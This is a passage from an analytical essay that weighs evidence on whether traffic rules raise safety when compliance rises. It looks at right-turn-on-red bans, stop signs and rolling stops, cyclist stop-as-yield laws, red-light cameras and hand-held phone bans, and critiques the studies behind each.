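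They also could not produce a new estimate. Almost every junction now allowed the turn, and engineers had banned it at the rest because those junctions looked dangerous, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. They could only measure how common the crashes were.

Federal records for 1982 to 1992 contained an average of 84 fatal crashes a year involving a right-turning vehicle at a junction where drivers could turn on red. The records didn't show whether the light was red, so Compton and Milton concluded that the yearly number of fatal crashes on red was between zero and 84, and perhaps closer to zero. Even 84 a year would be less than 0.2% of road deaths.

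They also used police data from Illinois, Indiana, Maryland and Missouri, which did identify turns on red. Over three to four years, the four states recorded 1,725 crashes of this kind, about 0.05% of all crashes. Only four were fatal, out of 2,194 fatal crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. All four happened in Indiana, which had less than a fifth of the 2,194 crashes. That would be unlikely if every state recorded turns on red equally well, so the other three may have missed some.

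Compton and Milton concluded that the impact on safety had been small. That reasonably describes the total, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that the law made right turns considerably more dangerous for people outside cars. A city deciding whether to ban the turn needs to know the absolute increase in injuries, because that determines how many a ban could prevent, while a pedestrian waiting to cross at a busy junction has more reason to care about the relative increase.

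### Making the turn illegal again

Several American cities have recently banned right turns on red again, at least at some junctions. In autumn 2021, San Francisco put up "No Turn on Red" signs at more than 50 junctions in the Tenderloin, a dense central neighbourhood. According to the *Tenderloin No Turn on Red Evaluation* by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, 92% of vehicles complied. Observers watched four junctions, one of them a control, and close calls between vehicles and pedestrians fell from five to one.

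Six close calls are too few to show that the signs worked. Even if the signs had no effect, a split of five to one or better would occur about 11% of the time, assuming that observers spent equal time at the junctions before and after. The drop of more than 70% in vehicles blocking or entering the crosswalk on red is stronger evidence.

Washington, DC ran a larger pilot in 2019. *Proposal for a “No Turn on Red” Program in Northwest Portland* (Corral and Veka, 2024) reproduces an evaluation of it by Joshua Wolfgram and three colleagues. Observers visited 74 junctions in February and March, then returned in April and May, at least four weeks after the new signs went up.

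| Event | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver fails to yield to a pedestrian on red | 166 | 13 | −92% |
| Driver fails to yield to a pedestrian on green | 322 | 132 | −59% |
| Turning vehicle forces another to brake or swerve | 124 | 4 | −97% |
| Vehicle stops in the crosswalk on red | 604 | 787 | +30% |

The drop from 166 to 13 is far too large to be chance, but it is hard to know how much of it the signs caused, because the pilot had no comparison group and the city chose sites partly for their crash history. Failures to yield on green also fell, which is odd because turning on green stayed legal. Wolfgram and colleagues suggest that drivers who have been waiting at a standstill yield more readily when the light changes. Something else may instead have differed between the two visits. Even if other factors explained the entire fall on green, failures to yield on red would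 still have dropped by 81% relative to failures on green.

The increase in vehicles stopping in the crosswalk is the opposite of what happened in San Francisco. Drivers in Washington apparently pulled forward out of habit, noticed the sign and stayed where they were. They might do this less as they get used to the ban. At four of the 252 approaches, drivers also failed to yield on green more often than before. These tended to be congested places, where a ban may just move the conflict to the green phase.

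Neither city's evaluation measured crashes, so the results support a ban only to the extent that close calls and failures to yield predict injuries.

Injuries are even harder to infer from the compliance rate. Day, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Static and Dynamic No Right Turn on Red Signs*, filmed eight junctions in Minnesota. At the two with ordinary metal signs, 92.4% of vehicles complied, almost the same as in San Francisco. But that figure includes drivers who couldn't have turned because they were stuck behind another car. Compliance by signal cycle was 80%, since at least one driver broke the ban in one of every five cycles, on average.

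Most of these violations endangered nobody. Day and colleagues recorded 849 illegal turns across all eight junctions, and six of them (0.7%) forced a pedestrian to change course. In Washington, observers counted 388 illegal turns after the new signs went up, and the 13 failures to yield on red amount to about 3% of that total. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ.

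Drivers may also choose fairly safe moments to break the rule. One of the Minnesota junctions had an electronic sign that lit up at set times of day and when a pedestrian pressed the button. Fewer signal cycles had a violation when a pedestrian had activated the sign. If drivers mostly ignore the ban when the crosswalk is empty, the remaining 8% of violations could carry much less than 8% of the original risk. They could carry much more than 8% if the drivers who ignore signs are also the ones who don't look.

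### The current dispute

Appleyard, Tanvir and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Right Turn on Red*, a study for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, that turning right on red is generally unsafe and reduces pollution only slightly. They expect that reduction to shrink further as more people drive electric cars. They recommend letting cities ban the turn by default and put up signs only where it is allowed, because putting a sign at every junction with a ban would be expensive.

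They report that right-turn collisions at signals in California caused 217 deaths from 2011 to 2022, or about 18 a year. Like the federal figure of 84, this includes turns on green. The National Motorists Association, which campaigns for drivers' rights, estimates far fewer deaths from turns on red. Its unpublished analysis of California data, described by Smart Cities Dive, found about one pedestrian death every two years, even fewer cyclist deaths, and roughly three serious injuries a year among the two groups combined.

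The two figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The first is too high as an estimate of deaths caused by turning on red. The second could be too low if police still often fail to record the colour of the light, as they did in the 1970s.

The sources also disagree less about severity than it may seem. Mineta Transportation Institute's *Safer Intersections* (2025) notes that turn-on-red crashes are a small share of all crashes but tend to be more severe for vulnerable road users. In the four-state data from 1994, 93% of turn-on-red crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist caused an injury, compared with about 15% of other turn-on-red crashes. But most of those injuries were probably minor compared with the injuries people suffer when a car hits them at full speed.

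Eric Dumbaugh, a planning professor at Florida Atlantic University, told Smart Cities Dive that a blanket ban on right turns on red is "no silver bullet". He worries that drivers will see it as illegitimate and oppose measures that would save more lives. Mike McGinn of the advocacy group America Walks argues that cities should put safety ahead of speed and that allowing the turn encourages drivers to overlook pedestrians. Dumbaugh's argument is about how many deaths a ban could prevent, but McGinn's is partly about what streets are for, which crash data can't settle.

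A recent decision in Alexandria, Virginia shows why the absolute number of crashes matters. In October 2026, a city board banned right turns on red at all of the roughly 100 junctions with signals in and around the Old Town, about half of which already had some restriction. Belmore (2026), in *Board bans right turns on red across Old Town*, reports that the city cited 73 pedestrian crashes in support. Nine of them involved a right turn on red, while 41 involved a left turn on green, which remains legal. Even with perfect compliance, the ban could have prevented at most 12% of those crashes, and probably fewer, since some would have happened on green instead. City staff say a separate measure addresses the left turns.

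In Washington, the dispute is also about who gets to decide. The city first allowed some right turns on red in 1979, after a Democratic Congress threatened to withhold energy funds, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to lift DC's 'right turn on red' ban* (2026), but it spent $250,000 on signs banning the turn at 3,100 traffic lights. A 2022 city law made the ban the default from January 2025.

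Republicans in Congress want to overturn the city's ban on right turns on red. In March 2026, a House committee approved, 21 to 19, Representative Scott Perry's bill to stop the city from banning the turn or using traffic cameras. Washingtonian's *DC Traffic Camera Ban Passes a Committee Vote in the House* (2026) reports that the bill would legalise the turn at every junction, including those where it has never been allowed.

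Crash counts since January 2025 are weak evidence of the effect of Washington's ban, because the city never fully funded the law and enforces it only where there are signs, as The 51st's *House Republicans move to kill D.C. traffic cameras* explains. Traffic deaths in the city fell by 52% in 2025, but the mayor, Muriel Bowser, attributed part of that to traffic cameras, and turns on red cause too few deaths to explain such a large fall.

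Perry and other Republicans argue that the ban causes congestion. In the 2019 pilot, the average queue of cars waiting to turn right grew by less than one vehicle. But at 17 of the 252 approaches, more cars failed to get through on the next green light. The city had screened the pilot sites for likely traffic problems, so a ban at every junction could cause longer delays.

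## Do stop signs prevent crashes, and does a full stop matter?

At a stop sign, drivers must stop completely, even if nobody else is there, and then give way to traffic that has priority. A driver who slows to walking pace, looks both ways and carries on has broken the rule about stopping but has still given way. So evidence that stop signs prevent crashes doesn't show that coming to a complete stop prevents them.

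### Adding stop signs to a junction

Many authorities have converted two-way stops, where only drivers on the minor road have to stop, to all-way stops, where everyone does, so researchers can compare crashes before and after. *The Safety Effect of Conversion to All-Way Stop Control* (Lovell and Hauer, 1986) covers urban junctions. *Evaluation of the Conversion from Two-Way Stop Sign Control to All-Way Stop* (Simpson and Hummer, 2010) covers 53 junctions in North Carolina, including rural ones with 55 mph limits. *Estimate of the Safety Effect of All-Way Stop Control Conversion in Washington* (Deng, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2020) covers 53 junctions in Washington, DC.

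| Change in crashes | Urban sites (1986) | North Carolina (2010) | Washington, DC (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | no figure | −68% | −36% |
| Injury crashes | −70% | −77% | −42% |
| Right-angle or frontal crashes | −75% | −75% | −83% |
| Pedestrian crashes | −43% | no figure | +137% |

The overall reduction was much smaller in Washington than in North Carolina, even though right-angle crashes fell at least as steeply. The mix of crashes probably explains much of the difference. According to NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, all-way stops suit junctions with a pattern of severe frontal crashes, and such crashes made up 818 of the 954 at its sites before conversion. If only right-angle crashes had changed in Washington, they would have had to make up about 43% of the total to produce a 36% overall reduction.

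The speed limit also seems to affect how much crashes fall. In North Carolina, they fell by nearly 80% at the sites with the highest limits and by about 50% at those with the lowest. At low-speed sites without flashing beacons, they fell by about 30%, which is close to the figure for Washington.

Picking junctions for their crash history can also exaggerate the estimated effect, because of regression to the mean. Simpson and Hummer corrected for this with the empirical Bayes method. Deng and colleagues used a randomly selected comparison group, which doesn't correct for it. If the city tended to convert junctions after bad years, the true effect there is smaller than 36%.

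The rise in pedestrian crashes in Washington was statistically significant, and it contradicts the 1986 result. Perhaps pedestrians stepped out because they expected every car to stop. The city may also have converted junctions where more people had started walking.

Simpson and Hummer separately counted crashes in which a driver ran the stop sign, meaning that a police officer noted it or the vehicle was going at least 20 mph at impact. These crashes fell by only 15%. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert two-way (without flashing beacons) to all-way stop control (without flashing beacons)* (2011) gives a 5.7% drop at the 33 sites without beacons, with a standard error of 15.2 percentage points, so they may not have fallen at all there. But frontal crashes at those sites fell by 70%.

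Crashes caused by running the sign therefore rose from 16% to 37% of the total. But conversion at least doubled the number of drivers facing a sign, since the minor roads carried no more than half the traffic. These crashes fell by more than half per driver facing a sign. They also happened at much lower speeds, presumably because the cross traffic now had to stop too. Ten people died at the 53 junctions before conversion and none died afterwards.

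### Junctions that hardly anyone uses

Stop signs can prevent few crashes at intersections where vehicles rarely meet. The American researchers Mounce and Stockton calculated how often vehicles on two crossing roads would arrive within three seconds of each other, then assumed that 33 in 100,000 such encounters end in a crash. By their estimate, two roads carrying 50 vehicles a day each would have about one crash every 45 years. Doubling the traffic on both roads would make crashes four times as frequent.

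*Guidelines for Removal of Traffic Control Devices in Rural Areas* (Souleyrette, Tenges and colleagues, 2005) compared ten years of crashes at 6,846 junctions between unpaved roads in Iowa. More than half of the junctions had no signs, and about 92% had no crashes in the decade. Among junctions with fewer than 150 vehicles a day, the study found no statistical difference in safety between those with stop signs and those without. Above that level, junctions without signs were less safe.

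The exact threshold is uncertain. One of their models gave a value nearer 100 vehicles a day, and the 150 figure came partly from a cost comparison that counted seven seconds of delay for each vehicle that stopped.

The comparison could also miss a benefit of the signs. Of the 29 county engineers who answered a survey, 25 said they considered past crashes before installing a stop sign, and 23 considered how well drivers could see. If engineers put signs at the more dangerous junctions, equal crash records would suggest that the signs helped. Still, crashes were so rare at both kinds of junction that any benefit must be small in absolute terms.

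### Do unneeded signs breed disregard?

American engineers call a stop sign unwarranted if the junction doesn't meet the criteria, or warrants, in the federal manual on traffic signs and signals. In 2005, an all-way stop could qualify if the junction had five crashes in a year that the signs might have prevented, or if both roads had heavy traffic and the minor one had long delays. An unwarranted sign could still prevent some crashes.

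Engineers often argue that unwarranted signs make drivers careless (for example, in Iowa State University's *What Is the Harm in Installing an Unwarranted Traffic Control Device?*, 2019). This could mean that drivers ignore the unwarranted sign itself, or that they get into the habit of ignoring signs elsewhere too. The evidence for the second effect is much weaker.

Drivers stop less often where they see little reason to. *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (Federal Highway Administration, 1989) reports observations of 31,212 vehicles at 142 stop signs in four states. About 74% of drivers failed to stop completely where the cross street carried up to 300 vehicles an hour, compared with 50% to 56% where it carried more than 900. Bretherton's review of more than 70 papers, as summarised by Souleyrette and colleagues, found 19 that reported poor compliance at unwarranted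 all-way stops.

In Star City, West Virginia, three junctions switched every summer from two-way to all-way stops to protect children. The share of drivers who didn't stop rose from 14.1% with two-way stops to 25.1% with all-way stops. But the higher figure probably includes main-road drivers who had no sign to obey in winter, so the rise doesn't show that anyone became more careless. Speeds between junctions barely changed, although 17 papers in Bretherton's review reported that drivers speed up between unwarranted signs to make up lost time.

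San Diego installed 23 all-way stops that its old policy didn't justify, and analysts later rescored them under a new points system. At the 14 junctions that passed, 6.8% of main-street drivers failed to stop, compared with 13.0% at the nine that didn't pass. Crashes fell significantly at the 14 and rose slightly at the nine.

The points system could have produced this apparent link between compliance and safety. A junction needed 25 points to qualify, and up to 15 could come from crashes in the year before installation. Crash numbers at the junctions that qualified were therefore likely to regress to the mean.

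Three papers in Bretherton's review reported that drivers complied better at justified stop signs after authorities removed unwarranted ones. Souleyrette and colleagues compared counties to test whether a habit of ignoring unneeded signs spreads to others. Counties with more signs than their traffic and terrain seemed to require mostly had lower crash rates, although one analysis suggested the opposite for junctions with more than about 125 vehicles a day.

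From this, they concluded that heavy use of stop signs doesn't appear to affect compliance. But they inferred compliance from crashes and didn't observe drivers, so they would have missed it if people in counties with many stop signs rolled through more often without crashing.

### How many drivers make a full stop?

In the federal study, 67.6% of drivers did not stop fully. More recent counts vary widely. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions. About 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled through and 5.5% didn't stop at all. In New Zealand, Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018) reports that one in three drivers failed to stop even when another vehicle was approaching. Drivers also tended to copy the car in front.

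Some of the variation in reported compliance comes from how a stop is defined. In Star City, researchers counted drivers as having practically stopped if they slowed to 3 mph or less, and about two-thirds of drivers in winter met that standard. A stricter observer would have recorded some of them as violators.

The federal observers also noted conflicts, which they defined as any case where the driver made another vehicle or a pedestrian change speed or direction. Adding up their counts gives the following:

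| What the driver did | Vehicles | Share causing a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Did not stop completely | 21,110 | 1.9% |
| Stopped completely by choice | 1,866 | 1.5% |
| Stopped because of cross traffic | 8,236 | 3.6% |

Overall, drivers who stopped caused conflicts more often than those who didn't (3.2% versus 1.9%). Cross traffic forces drivers to stop and also gives them someone to conflict with, so the higher rate doesn't mean that stopping is dangerous.

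The fairer comparison is between drivers who chose to stop and those who didn't stop, and the difference between these groups could easily be due to chance. If the difference were real and caused by stopping, full stops by everyone would prevent about 12% of all the conflicts. But people who stop on an empty road may also be more careful in general. The data also group drivers who rolled through slowly with those who barely braked, so the 1.9% could be an average that includes a small group with a much higher risk.

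Drivers who make a full stop can still fail to give way. On Iowa's quiet unpaved roads, most failure-to-yield crashes at stop signs happened after the driver had stopped and then pulled out in front of someone. A Minnesota study by Preston and Storm found the same pattern in 60% of right-angle crashes at rural junctions where only the minor road had stop signs. Those drivers would all count as compliant in a survey of full stops.

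### Laws that let cyclists yield

In 1982, Idaho allowed cyclists to treat stop signs as yield signs. Cyclists must slow to a reasonable speed and give way, but they need to stop only if safety requires it. Delaware passed a similar law in 2017, followed by Arkansas, Oregon, Washington and several other states. As with right turns on red, these laws raise compliance immediately even if nobody changes how they ride.

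Many cyclists do not stop fully, even when there is cross traffic. *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis* (Jackson, Barlow and colleagues, 2024), a report for NHTSA, reviewed observations from several cities. In Berkeley, California, only 3% of cyclists stopped fully when there was no cross traffic, but 57% did when there was, and the rest slowed down. In Chicago, 9% stopped fully with cross traffic present and 25% rode through at full speed. Berkeley's cyclists without cross traffic stopped fully less often than Chicago's cyclists with it, though they were surely taking less risk.

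Supporters of these laws often cite two figures, both in NHTSA's *bicyclist stop yield laws and safety fact sheet*. Cyclist injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5% in the year after the law, and crashes involving cyclists at stop signs in Delaware fell by 23% over 30 months. The Auto Consumer Alliance used both in testimony to Maryland legislators as confirmation that yielding is safer.

The Idaho figure is very weak evidence because it covers one year, has no comparison group and includes injuries unrelated to stop signs. If a quarter of the injuries happened at stop signs, those injuries would have had to fall by 58% to account for the whole decline. Jackson and colleagues also couldn't tell how Meggs, who published the figure in 2010, had calculated the injury rates.

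Delaware's figure can at least be compared with other bicycle crashes in the state, which fell by 8% over the same period. Bicycle crashes at stop signs therefore fell by about 16% relative to the rest. But the analysis came from Bike Delaware, the advocacy group credited with getting the law passed, and it didn't account for changes in how much people cycled at either kind of location.

Jackson and colleagues tried to do better by pairing four metropolitan areas that gained a law with four comparison areas, using two years of crashes before and after. They concluded that the laws were associated with fewer crashes. Their raw counts at stop signs don't obviously support this:

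| Areas | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that gained a law | 63 | 57 | −10% |
| Four comparison areas | 229 | 155 | −32% |

The conclusion depends on adjustments for estimated cycling and driving, which changed a lot during the pandemic. It also depends on an unusual model fitted to the logarithm of the running total of crashes. That curve flattens over time even if crashes continue at a constant rate, and each month's total includes all earlier crashes, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

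Two of the comparison areas were in Idaho, where the law had applied since 1982. The team reasoned that if the law worked, crash rates in neighbouring states would become more like Idaho's after they adopted it, but rates could converge for many other reasons. Without the two pairs that include Idaho, crashes rose from 31 to 35 in the areas that adopted the law and fell from 48 to 42 in the comparison areas. This difference is too small to show that the law caused harm either.

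*Evaluate the Safety Effects of Adopting a Stop-as-Yield Law for Cyclists* (Mahdinia, Griswold and colleagues, 2024) used monthly data from five states with such laws and five without. Bicycle crash rates were 8.5% higher when a law was in force, but the uncertainty range runs from about 3% lower to 21% higher. The study had to count all bicycle crashes because some states didn't record whether a crash happened at a junction. If a quarter of those crashes occurred at stop signs, a 16% reduction there would lower the total by only 4%, too small a change for this study to detect.

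None of these evaluations reports how much cyclists' stopping changed, and it may not have changed much. In a survey of Idaho, Oregon and Washington that Jackson and colleagues cite, only 30% of cyclists and 16% of other residents knew the law and what it meant. A law that few people know about and that permits what most cyclists already do might have no effect on crashes, even if full stops matter for safety.

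A simulator study at Oregon State University avoided part of this problem by teaching people about the law. According to Bend Bulletin's *Allowing bicyclists to roll through stop signs doesn’t reduce safety, researchers say* (2024), nearly 40 cyclists and 40 drivers took part before and after a lesson. Hurwitz, one of the researchers, concluded that laws letting cyclists roll through stop signs shouldn't significantly reduce safety. This finding is mildly reassuring, but people in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt.

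### How far the full-stop rate tracks crashes

Compliance can also fall sharply while safety improves. Philadelphia replaced traffic signals with all-way stop signs at intersections of one-way streets. In the federal study, fewer than 1% of vehicles ran a red light, while about two-thirds failed to stop fully at a stop sign, so the change almost certainly increased violations. Yet crashes fell by about 24%, according to *Crash reductions related to traffic signal removal in Philadelphia* (1997), which used the empirical Bayes method and a comparison group. An all-way stop gives every driver a reason to slow down, whereas drivers with a green light may cross at full speed.

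The full-stop rate is therefore a poor guide to how many crashes to expect. It counts rolling through carefully at 3 mph and running the sign at 40 mph as the same violation, and it counts drivers who stop and then pull out in front of someone as compliant. No study cited here shows that raising the rate reduces crashes.

Stop-sign violations can still be harmful. Drivers who ran the sign were involved in 37% of the remaining crashes at North Carolina's converted junctions, while only 5.5% of drivers in Connecticut made no attempt to stop. The places and definitions differ, but a small minority of drivers appears to cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Rolling stops may also be riskier where small children cross, and they have prompted a recall of driving software. An observer could probably predict crashes better by recording each vehicle's speed at the line and whether anyone else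 had to brake.

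## When enforcement raises compliance, does total harm fall?

Red-light cameras and bans on hand-held phones have both increased compliance, and researchers have counted crashes before and after. The cameras reduced one kind of crash and increased another. Several phone bans cut phone use by 40% or more without a visible drop in insurance claims, although some broader bans seem to have worked better.

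### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter a junction after the light has turned red, and the registered owner gets a fine in the post. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, reviewed 38 studies, mostly from the United States and Australia. They combined the results where they could:

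| Outcome at junctions with cameras | Change |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes | −20% |
| Right-angle crashes | −24% |
| Right-angle crashes with injuries | −29% |
| Rear-end crashes | +19% |
| All crashes | −2% |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the last, which could be anything from a 9% fall to a 7% rise.

Only three of the 38 studies measured violations, and those three measured nothing else, so none can show how far crashes fell for a given rise in compliance. The evidence that cameras raise compliance is still good. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) cites observations at eight junctions where red-light running fell by 67% in the eight months after cameras went up.

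The crash estimates are less certain than the table suggests. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and Cohn and colleagues rated only five as having a low risk of bias throughout. Studies that corrected for regression to the mean tended to find smaller falls in right-angle injury crashes. Those that controlled better for other confounders found no significant fall in right-angle crashes.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) is one of the more careful studies. It covers 132 junctions in seven American cities and counties and uses the empirical Bayes method.

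| Type of crash | Expected without cameras | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 |
| Rear-end | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 |
| Right-angle, definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 |
| Rear-end, definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 |

The cameras therefore left the total almost unchanged. Crashes with definite injuries fell from 482 to 459, or about 5%, much less than the 20% in the review.

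To compare right-angle and rear-end crashes, the researchers gave each type a cost that included medical bills, lost work and reduced quality of life. A right-angle crash with an injury cost about $64,000 on average, and a rear-end crash with an injury about $54,000. On this basis, the cameras saved about $39,000 per junction per year, or $50,000 excluding crashes that only damaged property, which police in several places under-report.

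The saving doesn't include the cost of the cameras, which Gallagher and Fisher put at almost $90,000 a year for each camera in Houston. That is more than the saving, even after adjusting for inflation. Fines may cover this cost for a city, but the money still comes from drivers.

### Why the camera studies disagree

Houston had cameras at 66 junctions until November 2010, when residents voted to ban them and the city immediately switched them off. Gallagher and Fisher compared crashes at these junctions with crashes at similar Houston junctions that had never had a camera. After the switch-off, angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Since angle crashes made up only about a third of the total, the two changes roughly cancelled out, and total crashes fell by a statistically insignificant 3%.

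Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein had reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same cameras. Their *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras* estimated that a single camera reduced collisions at a junction by almost 30%.

One likely reason is regression to the mean, since those studies measured what happened when cameras were installed. Houston seems to have chosen junctions that had an unusually bad year in 2003. Crashes at those junctions fell by about half by 2010, but so did crashes at the most dangerous junctions in San Antonio, which never had cameras. Studying the referendum avoids this problem because it removed every camera at once, regardless of each junction's recent crash record.

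Gallagher and Fisher's own results also depend on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Angle crashes after removal | Other crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston junctions with similar crashes in 2008–2010 | +26% | −18% | −3% |
| Houston junctions with similar crashes in 2003–2005 | +10% | −9% | −3% |
| Dallas junctions that kept their cameras | about 0 | −28% | −17% |

None of the changes in the last column or the middle row is significant. The finding that total crashes didn't rise is fairly robust, but the 26% figure isn't.

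The types of crash researchers count matter just as much. *Effects of Red Light Running Camera Systems Installation and Then Deactivation* (Ko, Geedipally and colleagues, 2017) covers 48 of the Houston junctions and concludes that removing the cameras made them more dangerous. It counts crashes caused by running a red light, which rose by 20% after the removal. Right-angle crashes of this kind rose by 23%, close to Gallagher and Fisher's main estimate for angle crashes. The two teams disagree mostly about whether to include the rear-end crashes that cameras seem to cause. I think a city deciding whether to have cameras should clearly include those crashes.

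Ko and colleagues also estimated that installing the cameras had cut red-light-running crashes by 37%. With a 20% rise after the cameras were removed, these crashes would still be 24% below their original level. The 37% probably includes some of the decline that was happening anyway. Drivers might instead have kept their better habits, but this is less likely because Gallagher and Fisher cite a study in which red-light running returned to its old level within a year of the cameras' removal.

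Cameras can also affect junctions that don't have them. If drivers don't know exactly where the cameras are, they may stop more reliably everywhere. Comparing camera junctions with their neighbours would then understate the benefit, because the neighbours improved too. Ko and colleagues found some support for this, as red-light-running crashes near the camera junctions rose more than expected after the cameras were switched off.

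But drivers may also take other routes to avoid the cameras, which would move crashes elsewhere and make the cameras look more effective than they are. Gallagher and Fisher estimated that traffic at the camera junctions rose by between 0% and 18% after the switch-off, though no estimate was significant. To limit both problems, they excluded comparison junctions within half a mile of a camera.

The Houston study's evidence is weakest on injuries. Injury crashes appeared to fall by 30% after the cameras were removed, or by about 26 a year across all 66 junctions, but this was only marginally significant. When Gallagher and Fisher weighted injuries by cost, their central estimate was that the cameras had increased the total by 12%, but the margin of error extended to a 31% reduction. That range includes the 20% fall in injury crashes reported in the review, so the two results conflict less than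 their conclusions suggest.

Cameras probably work best where right-angle crashes are common and rear-end crashes are rare, as the federal researchers found when they compared sites. Gallagher similarly suggested to Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, that cameras could help at junctions with many right-angle crashes year after year. Requiring several bad years before installing a camera would also make regression to the mean less of a problem.

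### Bans on hand-held phones

In 2001, New York was the first American state to ban hand-held calls while driving. In 2009, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, checked whether collision claims had fallen after this ban and three later ones. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), had already observed large falls in phone use in three of the four places.

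| Ban | Observed hand-held use | Collision claims, compared with nearby places |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2001 | −47% | +3% |
| Washington, DC, 2004 | −41% | −5% or 0%, depending on the comparison |
| Connecticut, 2005 | −76% | +4% |
| California, 2008 | no figure | −1% |

The increases in New York and Connecticut were statistically significant, but it is hard to see why a ban would cause crashes, and the analysts suspected a statistical artefact. If they were right, the method could also have missed a real fall of 3% or 4%.

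The federal government paid for police crackdowns and advertising against drivers' hand-held phone use and texting in Hartford, Connecticut, and Syracuse, New York, in four waves from April 2010 to April 2011. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Evaluation of U.S. DOT special enforcement campaigns for hand-held cellphone and texting* (2013), hand-held calls in Hartford fell by 50% relative to two comparison cities, and texting fell by 68%. Yet collision claims in Hartford's county rose by 3.3% relative to the comparison county, a difference that could easily be chance. Claims around Syracuse didn't fall either, but the campaign there was a weaker test because hand-held calls fell by 32% in Syracuse and by 40% in Albany, which had no campaign.

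Studies of crashes have more mixed results. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Hands-free Cellphone Laws Associated with Fewer Driver Deaths* (2021) describes research led by Motao Zhu, who suggests greater compliance as one possible reason for the association. Insurance Journal (2021) reports Zhu's estimate that the laws prevent about 140 driver deaths and 13,900 driver injuries a year.

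In 2017, California, Oregon and Washington replaced bans on calling and texting with broader bans on almost any handling of a phone. *The association between strengthened cellphone laws and police-reported rear-end crash rates* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023) examined rear-end crashes, which are especially likely when a driver is looking at a screen. Relative to Colorado and Idaho, rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 8.8% in Oregon and 10.9% in Washington but didn't change in California. The paper suggests that differences in the laws' wording, enforcement and penalties may explain the different results.

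More recent evaluations mostly measure phone use. Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Evaluation of Arizona’s statewide handheld cellphone ban using roadside observation and telematics*, compared Arizona with Nevada, using roadside observers and data from insurers' phone apps. By 2024, Arizona drivers spent 26% less of their driving time on hand-held calls. But they typed and scrolled slightly more than before, even though the law banned holding a phone at all.

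Some official figures for crashes prevented by newer laws are estimates, not counts. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Colorado’s hands-free law linked to 4.7% drop in distracted driving* (2026) credits the state's law with preventing nearly 600 crashes. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a company that collects driving data from phones, estimated that number from the drop in distracted driving. The company's *Distracted Driving Down in First Year of Iowa's Hands-Free Law* (2026) also estimates that Iowa avoided 470 crashes. Such estimates assume that less phone use leads to fewer crashes, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

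Colorado state troopers investigated nearly 9% fewer crashes involving inattentive drivers in 2025 than in 2024, according to the broadcaster KOAA. This is mildly encouraging, but the figure has no comparison group, and troopers can't always tell whether a driver was paying attention.

### Why claims did not follow phone use

Drivers banned from holding a phone may switch to hands-free calls. Work Truck, a trade magazine, reports that hand-held and hands-free calls impair driving about equally in simulators. If they are also equally dangerous on the road, a driver who switches obeys the law but is no safer. Some drivers do switch, but that can't fully explain why a ban might fail to reduce crashes. IIHS's *Bans reduce phone use, but what about crashes?* (2014) notes that drivers in states with bans reported more hands-free use than drivers elsewhere but less phone use overall.

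Other drivers may hold their phones lower, where observers and police can't see them. The Arizona data partly test this, because an app can detect phone use that an observer misses. Observers saw a small drop in typing and scrolling while the apps recorded a small rise, which is what we would expect if drivers were hiding their phones, but the observed drop could be due to chance. For calls, the apps recorded a bigger drop than the observers did, so roadside counts don't always overstate compliance.

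Weak enforcement may explain some of the Arizona results. IIHS's *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) reports that state police issued a third fewer citations in 2024 than in 2021. Weak enforcement can't explain the Hartford results, because police there enforced the ban heavily and drivers visibly responded.

Claims may still have fallen, but by too little to detect. Suppose that 5% of drivers are on a hand-held call at any moment and that calling quadruples their risk. Halving those calls would prevent about 6.5% of all crashes. California's claims data rule out a fall that large, since the margin of error runs from about a 4% fall to a 1% rise. But if calling only doubles the risk, the expected fall is 2.4%, which the data can't rule out.

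A similar calculation for Hartford gives a larger expected effect, because texting fell too. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles*, a 2025 simulator study, cites an estimate that texting multiplies crash risk by about 6.1. If calling doubles the risk, the changes in Hartford should have prevented about 12% of crashes among the drivers affected. The margin of error for the county's claims runs from −1.8% to +8.6%, which seems to easily exclude a drop that large.

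But the campaign took place in the city, while the claims came from the whole county. If the campaign changed the habits of only a sixth of the county's drivers, the expected fall shrinks to about 2%, which is roughly the smallest fall the data can rule out. The Hartford results are therefore weaker evidence against phone enforcement than they first appear, though they make it unlikely that the campaign greatly reduced crashes across the county.

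### How compliance can rise faster than harm falls

The rear-end crashes at camera junctions are a case of displacement. A driver close to the junction when the light turns yellow may be unable to stop comfortably or get through before red. Many drivers in this position would carry on if there were no camera, but the threat of a fine makes some brake hard, and the car behind may hit them.

How much harm moved in this way depends on how we measure it. In the federal study, the additional rear-end crashes offset 99% of the reduction in right-angle crashes, so an evaluator who counts every crash equally would find almost no benefit from the cameras. The additional rear-end crashes offset 58% of the reduction in definite-injury crashes and only about 32% of the reduction in costs.

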